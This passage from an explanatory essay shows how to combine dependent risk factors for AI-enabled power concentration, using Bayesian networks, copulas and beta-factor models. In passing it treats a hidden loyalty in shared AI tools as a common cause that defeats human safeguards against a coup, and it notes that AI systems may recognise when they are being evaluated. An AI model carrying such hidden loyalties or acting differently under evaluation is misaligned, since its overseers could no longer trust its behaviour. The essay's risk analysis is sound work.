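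The experts assigned most of the responsibility for managing the risks to AI developers and governments. Saeri and colleagues argue that these two safeguards could weaken together, because competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage and also gives developers a reason to press for looser regulation. Multiplying the chance that companies fail by the chance that governments fail, as if they were independent, would then underestimate the chance that both fail.

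Precautions reduced the figure for power centralization by 7 percentage points and the figure for competitive dynamics, which started slightly lower, by 10. One expert explained that the companies building AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, so their advantage is self-reinforcing.

### Catastrophes without loss of control

In 2023, entrants to a contest on AI risk estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives by 2070. They put the chance at 5.7% for catastrophes where people lose control of the AI and 6.0% for those where they don't. Their main examples of the second group were engineered pandemics and nuclear winter, so the 6.0% isn't an estimate of human dictatorship.

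But they stated their assumptions about dependence openly. Assuming a catastrophe and mild competition, they put the chance of a single dominant AI at 75% after a fast takeoff and 50% after a slow one. With intense competition, they lowered the slow-takeoff estimate to 30%. These numbers are guesses, but readers can replace any of them with their own.

### Caplan's thousand years

Long before the current debate about AI, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated the risk of a totalitarian world government that emerges within the next thousand years and lasts for at least another thousand. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he gave this an unconditional probability of 5%. He also quoted the passage on Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes the true risk as much lower.

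The estimate combines the chance that such a government emerges with the chance that it then lasts. History is a poor guide to the second chance, although it seems to suggest that the chance is small. On Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that Hitler's regime survived less than thirteen years and that the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, and he asked whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. All of them had foreign rivals, and Hitler's fell to foreign armies, but a world government would have no such rivals.

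According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan thought totalitarianism would be more stable if no free country remained for comparison, or if technology improved surveillance, controlled behaviour or extended dictators' lives. Better surveillance could also help a regime take power. An unconditional estimate of 5% averages over futures with and without these conditions. In an invented example, it could combine a 21% risk in the fifth of futures that have some kind of world government with a 1% risk in the rest. This example assumes that a free world government can later turn totalitarian and that a totalitarian one can also arise by conquest.

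Converting the estimate to a shorter period also requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If it is spread evenly over a thousand years, 5% is about 0.5% per century. If advanced AI arrives this century and accounts for most of the risk, nearly all of the 5% could fall in this century.

### Which figures can be compared

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate | Treatment of dependence |
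|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, on AXRP | AI-enabled coup in the United States | None given | 10% | Two uncertain steps; overlap between routes left open |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least two more of the ten largest economies become authoritarian | By 2040 | About 25% if progress is rapid | Conditional on a scenario that combines several factors |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from power centralization | By late 2030 | 18%, or 11% with precautions | Each risk rated separately; no joint probability |
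| Caplan | Totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years | Begins within a thousand years | 5% | Averages over all conditions |

The Delphi panel's 18% by 2030 is for an event that includes large financial losses, so its members aren't necessarily more worried about coups than Davidson is. The events behind Davidson's 10% and LEAP's 25% overlap only partly. A coup in the United States alone would raise the number of authoritarian economies from two to three, below LEAP's threshold. That threshold could be reached without a US coup if Italy and Japan became authoritarian. Caplan's event is far more extreme than the others and doesn't require AI.

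The average of the four numbers would therefore not be the probability of any specific event. Comparisons are safest within a single survey, where the same people answered the same question under two scenarios, as with the Delphi panel's 18% and 11%.

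## Building a joint estimate with scenario trees, Bayesian networks and copulas

No one has published a joint probability for the five risk factors, so a forecaster who wants one has to estimate it. She can lay out possible sequences of events in a scenario tree, draw the causal links in a Bayesian network, or combine her separate probabilities with a mathematical function called a copula.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current AI risk models assume risk factors are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection.

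### Scenario trees

A scenario tree starts with one question, such as whether a software-only intelligence explosion happens, and has a branch for each answer. Each branch splits again at the next question. The forecaster gives every branch a conditional probability and uses the chain rule to find the probability of each path.

Engineers call this an event tree. It runs forward from a first mishap, such as a loss of coolant, while a fault tree runs backward from the disaster to its causes. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of both was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

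A scenario tree doesn't require independent factors, because the forecaster can give secrecy a different probability on every branch where it appears. But five yes-or-no factors produce 32 paths, and the last factor alone needs 16 probabilities. Few people have a considered view on how likely automated enforcement is after an explosion with a slow takeoff, a large lead and no secrecy. A forecaster who gets tired and writes 40% on all 16 branches has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that enforcement is independent of the other four factors. She can save effort by ending a branch once the remaining answers no longer matter to her.

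The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of choosing the questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three highly skilled general forecasters which events would most change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. A question scored well if it was likely to change their estimates a lot, so a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scored badly.

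This method's questions with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. One of the best would also be useful for forecasting power concentration. It asks whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. But the method is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

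### A Bayesian network for the five factors

A Bayesian network consists of a diagram, with an arrow from each factor to the factors it directly affects, and a table of probabilities for each factor. It needs fewer numbers than a scenario tree because each table has to cover only the combinations of that factor's direct causes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such networks to model cyberattacks that involve AI.

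A Bayesian network needs fewer probabilities because it leaves out some arrows. When a forecaster draws no arrow between two factors that share one cause, she assumes they are independent once she knows whether that cause occurred. In the simplest network for the five factors, the only arrows run from a software-only explosion to each of the other four. All the probabilities here are invented, including the 40% chance of an explosion.

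| Factor | If an explosion happens | If it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 80% | 10% | 38% |
| Large capability lead | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Secrecy | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Automated enforcement | 50% | 30% | 38% |

The forecaster has supplied nine numbers instead of 31, and the overall probabilities follow from them. For example, the probability of a large lead is 40% × 50% + 60% × 10%, or 26%.

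Multiplying the five marginal probabilities gives 0.6%. The network gives:

40% × 80% × 50% × 60% × 50% = 4.8%

This is almost eight times the product of the marginals but well below the Fréchet upper bound of 26%. The chance that none of the five factors occurs also rises, from 9.9% under independence to 23.8%.

The correction is much smaller for routes that need fewer factors. If a plot requires only secrecy and automated enforcement, both occur 17.4% of the time in this network, compared with 16.0% if they were independent. The difference is small because an explosion affects each factor only moderately. Applying the eightfold correction from the five-factor case here would greatly overstate the probability.

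The 4.8% is also not the probability of power concentration. To estimate that, she has to add power concentration to the network as an outcome, with arrows from all five factors. Its table would need 32 more probabilities, one for each combination of the factors. She can reduce that number by grouping combinations that make the same coup mechanisms possible.

### Adding a government response

The simple network leaves out the resistance that a visible explosion might provoke. Suppose the chance that the government responds after an explosion is 30% if the leading company has kept its progress secret and 80% if it hasn't. The chance of a large lead is then 20% if the government responds and 80% if it doesn't. The chances without an explosion stay the same.

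Secrecy has a 60% chance after an explosion, so the government responds half the time:

60% × 30% + 40% × 80% = 50%

A large lead after an explosion therefore still has a 50% chance, and all five marginal probabilities are the same as before. But the joint probability rises from 4.8% to 6.0%. When secrecy accompanies an explosion, the chance of a large lead is now 62%:

30% × 20% + 70% × 80% = 62%

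Without secrecy it is 32%. Secrecy makes a government response less likely, and a response makes a large lead less likely, so secrecy makes a large lead more likely. Including the government response has therefore raised the probability that all five factors occur. If the chance of a response were 50% with or without secrecy, the joint probability would still be 4.8%.

If inspectors work inside the company and the government responds 90% of the time regardless of secrecy, the chance of a large lead after an explosion is only 26%, and the joint probability falls to 2.5%. The forecaster therefore needs to know both how often the government would respond on average and whether it would still respond if the company tried to hide its progress.

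### How new information changes the estimate

A network also lets the forecaster update all her probabilities when she learns something. If she learns that a large lead exists, she can work backward to the chance that an explosion caused it:

P(explosion | large lead) = (40% × 50%) / 26% = 77%

She then recalculates the other factors with 77% in place of 40%. The last column of the table uses the network in which secrecy makes a government response less likely.

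| Factor | At first | After learning of an explosion | After learning of a large lead | The same, with government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 40% | 100% | 77% | 77% |
| Fast takeoff | 38% | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| Large lead | 26% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Secrecy | 42% | 60% | 53% | 64% |
| Automated enforcement | 38% | 50% | 45% | 45% |

A large lead doesn't cause enforcement here, or enforcement a lead, but the lead raises the chance of enforcement only because it is evidence of an explosion. If the forecaster already knows about the explosion, learning of the lead doesn't change her estimate for enforcement. It still raises her estimate for secrecy from 60% to 74% when the government response is included, because a lead that survived suggests that the government never noticed it.

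Learning that something is true can change an estimate by a different amount than making it true. Suppose a law would end secrecy completely. In the network with a government response, the law lowers the chance of a large lead from 26% to 19%. If the forecaster discovers that there is no secrecy even without the law, the chance falls to 16%, because openness is also evidence that no explosion has happened. Someone who estimated the law's effect by comparing open and secretive worlds would therefore overestimate its benefit.

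To make this distinction, the arrows have to represent causes. The main precedent for such a network, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), maps the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI and describes software that can attach probabilities to them. Its arrows don't always represent causes. An arrow means only that information about one thing should change one's estimate of another.

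The part of the map in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* covers several of the same links as the worked network. In this map, an intelligence explosion leads to a faster takeoff, which makes AI capability more likely to be concentrated in a few projects. Speed affects concentration through how easily followers catch up and how much companies keep secret. There is no direct arrow between the two because progress could accelerate equally everywhere.

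The map also records where well-known thinkers disagree. It describes both Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky as expecting capability to be concentrated. In the worked network, they might agree on the 40% chance of an explosion but disagree on the 50% chance of a large lead given an explosion. MTAIR is more useful for choosing which links to include than for supplying numbers, and its final outcomes concern failures of AI control rather than human dictatorship.

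Bayesian networks also can't contain loops. A large lead may help a company win contracts to automate the police, and those contracts may then pay for research that extends its lead. To represent this, the forecaster has to split the factors by date, so that a lead in 2028 affects enforcement in 2029, which affects the lead in 2030. Jackson and colleagues say that this is feasible but adds many parameters and much uncertainty.

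### Copulas

A forecaster may have probabilities for the separate factors but no causal account of how they are related. A copula lets her choose the dependence separately. Perrier uses copulas for chains of business processes and cites the theorem behind them, proved by the mathematician Abe Sklar:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Each Fᵢ converts a quantity, such as the length of a lead in months, into its position in its own distribution, from 0 for the lowest possible value to 1 for the highest. The copula C describes how these positions vary together. The forecaster can therefore revise her estimate of lead length without changing her view of how it relates to takeoff speed.

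For yes-or-no factors, she can assume that each factor has a hidden score and occurs when that score is above a threshold. A Gaussian copula gives the scores the same dependence as a multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Calculating the probability that several scores are all above their thresholds usually takes a computer, but one case has an exact answer.

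Suppose each of n factors has a 50% chance, and every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5. Scores with this correlation can come from a shared random draw, Z₀, and a separate one for each factor:

Score of factor i = (Z₀ + Zᵢ) / √2

All the draws are independent and come from the same normal distribution with an average of zero. Factor i occurs when its score is positive, which means that Zᵢ is greater than −Z₀. The normal distribution is symmetrical, so −Z₀ behaves like one more draw of the same kind. All n factors occur when −Z₀ is the smallest of these n + 1 draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so:

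P(all n factors occur) = 1 / (n + 1)

All five factors therefore occur together with probability 1/6, or 16.7%, compared with 3.1% under independence. The number of factors that occur depends on where −Z₀ ranks among the six draws, and every rank is equally likely, so every count from zero to five has a 16.7% chance.

The correlation of 0.5 applies to the hidden scores, not to the events. Two of these factors occur together a third of the time, so the events have a correlation of only 0.33. If the forecaster believes that the events themselves have a correlation of 0.5, she needs a score correlation of about 0.71. Entering 0.5 would make her joint probability too low.

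She also has to choose a correlation for every pair. Five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45, so people often use one correlation for all of them, as in this example. A single shared correlation can't represent a factor that provokes resistance to another. A copula also has no causal arrows, so it can't show what would happen if a law ended secrecy.

### Tail dependence and the credit crisis

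Two copulas can give similar probabilities for ordinary events but different probabilities for rare ones. Tail dependence measures whether extreme values occur together. An analyst calculates the chance that one quantity is in its most extreme 5%, given that another is in its own most extreme 5%, then repeats the calculation for 1%, 0.1% and so on. If the chance approaches zero, the quantities have no tail dependence.

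The Gaussian copula has none unless the correlation is perfect. Suppose one score is at a high value x and the correlation is ρ. The other score then has an average of ρx and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). To reach x as well, it has to be above its average by this many standard deviations:

x × √((1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.58x. As x grows, it grows without limit, so the chance of a normal variable being that far above its average shrinks towards zero.

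| Chance of each event | Chance of the second event, given the first |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

These figures are for a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. Even in the last row, the second event is about 50 times as likely as under independence, so events can still be dependent without tail dependence. The t copula, a common alternative, gives very different results for rare events. It multiplies all the hidden scores by the same random positive number, so in some cases they all become extreme together. With a correlation of 0.5 and its "degrees of freedom" setting at 4, the chance of the second event levels off at about 25% as the events become rarer.

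Multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change whether it is above zero, so the t copula gives the same 16.7% for five factors at 50% each. A forecaster who tested both copulas on that case would see no difference. The choice matters when estimating, say, the chance that several security systems with 0.1% failure rates all fail in the same year.

Banks made a costly choice of this kind before 2008, when they used Gaussian copula models to estimate losses on pools of loans or bonds (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014, *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*). Investors could buy different slices of the losses from such a pool. The safest slices lost money only if many borrowers defaulted, so their value depended heavily on whether defaults came together. A model without tail dependence, such as the Gaussian copula, can give mass defaults too low a probability, which makes those slices look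 safer than they are. When house prices fell across the United States, many borrowers defaulted at once.

Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, blamed the Gaussian copula formula for the financial crisis and wrote that people largely ignored warnings about its limits because it was making them so much money. The formula's lack of tail dependence can't explain the whole crisis, since a bank that underestimates each borrower's risk will misprice the pool with any copula. Ignorance of the model's faults isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the banks' modellers interviewed for MacKenzie and Spears (2014), *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, didn't accept its results uncritically and were sometimes highly critical of Gaussian copulas.

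The Gaussian copula also remained in use after the crisis. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street is Alive and Well* quotes a later paper by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, on how banks model losses from events such as fraud and system failures. Of the banks that used copulas for this, 83% used a Gaussian one.

### Safeguards that fail together

Nuclear engineers have a simpler method for backup systems. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause that disables all the similar components at once. The other failures are independent. If each component fails with a small probability p, the chance that all n fail is approximately:

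βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose each pump in a plant has a 1% chance of failing and β is 10%. The chance that two pumps both fail is about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Adding a third pump lowers the chance that all of them fail only to 0.10%, because a shared cause would disable that pump too.

The same idea applies to safeguards against a coup. In the earlier example, company auditors, military testers and officers who could refuse orders each had a 50% chance of failing. Let a shared cause, such as a hidden loyalty in the AI tools they all use, account for 40% of each safeguard's failures. It then defeats all of them 20% of the time. When it doesn't, each must fail 37.5% of the time to keep its overall chance at 50%. (The approximation above isn't accurate for such common failures.) All three safeguards fail with this probability:

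20% + 80% × 0.375³ = 24%

If the safeguards failed independently, the estimate would be 12.5% rather than 24%. Adding a fourth safeguard that relied on the same tools would lower the 24% only to 22%, and adding more like it could never bring the estimate below 20%. Giving the auditors different tools could help far more, if it removed the shared cause without making any safeguard worse.

Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures, but nobody has such records for AI safeguards. A forecaster therefore has to guess β, perhaps from how many tools, suppliers and managers the safeguards share. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls for better ways to find correlated failures across AI systems, since current methods often cover only one system at a time.

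### Getting the numbers

Experts often disagree widely about the inputs. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model, notes that one expert may say 15% where another says 80%. A few of Carlsmith's reviewers were reluctant to accept his list of premises at all, so they disagreed about the structure of the model as well as its numbers.

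The interactive model represents this disagreement by giving each of the six probabilities a range of possible values. As the ranges get wider, the median estimate of catastrophe falls from 5% to about 0.75%, which seems to show that ignorance makes the world safer. But the mean hardly changes, and the mean is the right figure for someone who wants a single probability. For two uncertain probabilities x and y, it follows this rule:

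E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

E means the average, and the covariance, cov(x, y), is positive if x and y tend to be high together. The model sets every covariance to zero, although according to its description they are "likely not really zero". A forecaster who copied this assumption would leave out the epistemic dependence described earlier.

Estimates of conditional probabilities are particularly unstable, because people rarely think about the situations they describe. McCaslin and colleagues list conditional forecasts, low probabilities and very quick answers among the difficulties of their own study. Someone may put the chance of secrecy after an explosion at 60% on Monday and 45% on Friday without having learned anything. A forecaster can check her answers by working out the reverse probability they imply. If they imply that an explosion is 77% likely given a large lead, and that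 seems absurd to her, at least one of her answers needs to change.

Experts may also interpret the same question differently. One may take "a large lead" to mean a year, another a thousandfold gap in effective compute. The MTAIR researchers therefore planned to begin without numbers. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes asking people to sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. The researchers also acknowledge that the map of concepts may be more valuable than the estimates.

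Language models can speed up parts of this work. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used them to turn written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into Bayesian networks in minutes instead of weeks, though he calls the extraction imperfect. Researchers have also used language models in place of experts. Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to use AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems, especially as the systems get better at recognising when they are being evaluated.

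None of these methods justifies much precision. In the simple five-factor network, lowering each of the five numbers that produce the 4.8% by ten percentage points gives 1.7%, and raising each by ten points gives 11.3%. Few forecasters could be confident that their guesses are accurate to within ten points. A range of about 2% to 11% therefore reflects the uncertainty better than 4.8% does, and even that range assumes the network's structure is correct.

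The joint probability is about nine times the product of the marginals in the low case and about six times in the high case, so this ratio varies less than the joint probability itself. The forecaster can therefore be more confident that multiplying the marginals gives an answer several times too low than she can be in any particular estimate of the joint probability. This holds only if she is right that an explosion makes the other four factors more likely.

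### When a rough tree is enough

More detail can make an estimate worse. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling the dependence explicitly can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. Participants in the workshop behind their paper also doubted that complex models were worth building with so little data.

A rough tree may have only one split. The forecaster gives an explosion a 40% chance, then estimates how likely the other four factors are to occur together if it happens. If she says 10%, her joint estimate is 4%. This takes two numbers instead of the network's nine and gives almost the same answer. A one-split tree is enough if one common cause accounts for most of the dependence and she would make the same decision at 2% as at 8%.

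She should add another split only where it could change her decision. A split on secrecy is worth adding if she thinks secrecy might determine whether the government responds, but a split between a nine-month and a twelve-month takeoff probably isn't. A second rough tree with a different structure also helps, perhaps one that starts with rivalry between great powers instead of an intelligence explosion. If the same policy comes out best in both trees, she can be more confident in it even if their probabilities differ. The gradual routes need their own tree because they can substitute for a route that a law closes.

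A Bayesian network is worth the extra work when an analyst wants to compare policies that act on different links, or expects to update her estimate as news arrives. A copula suits quantities that she can estimate separately, such as the length of a lead and the speed of a takeoff, when she can't say which causes which. For backup safeguards, the beta-factor model may be enough, because to use it she has to consider what could defeat all of them at once.
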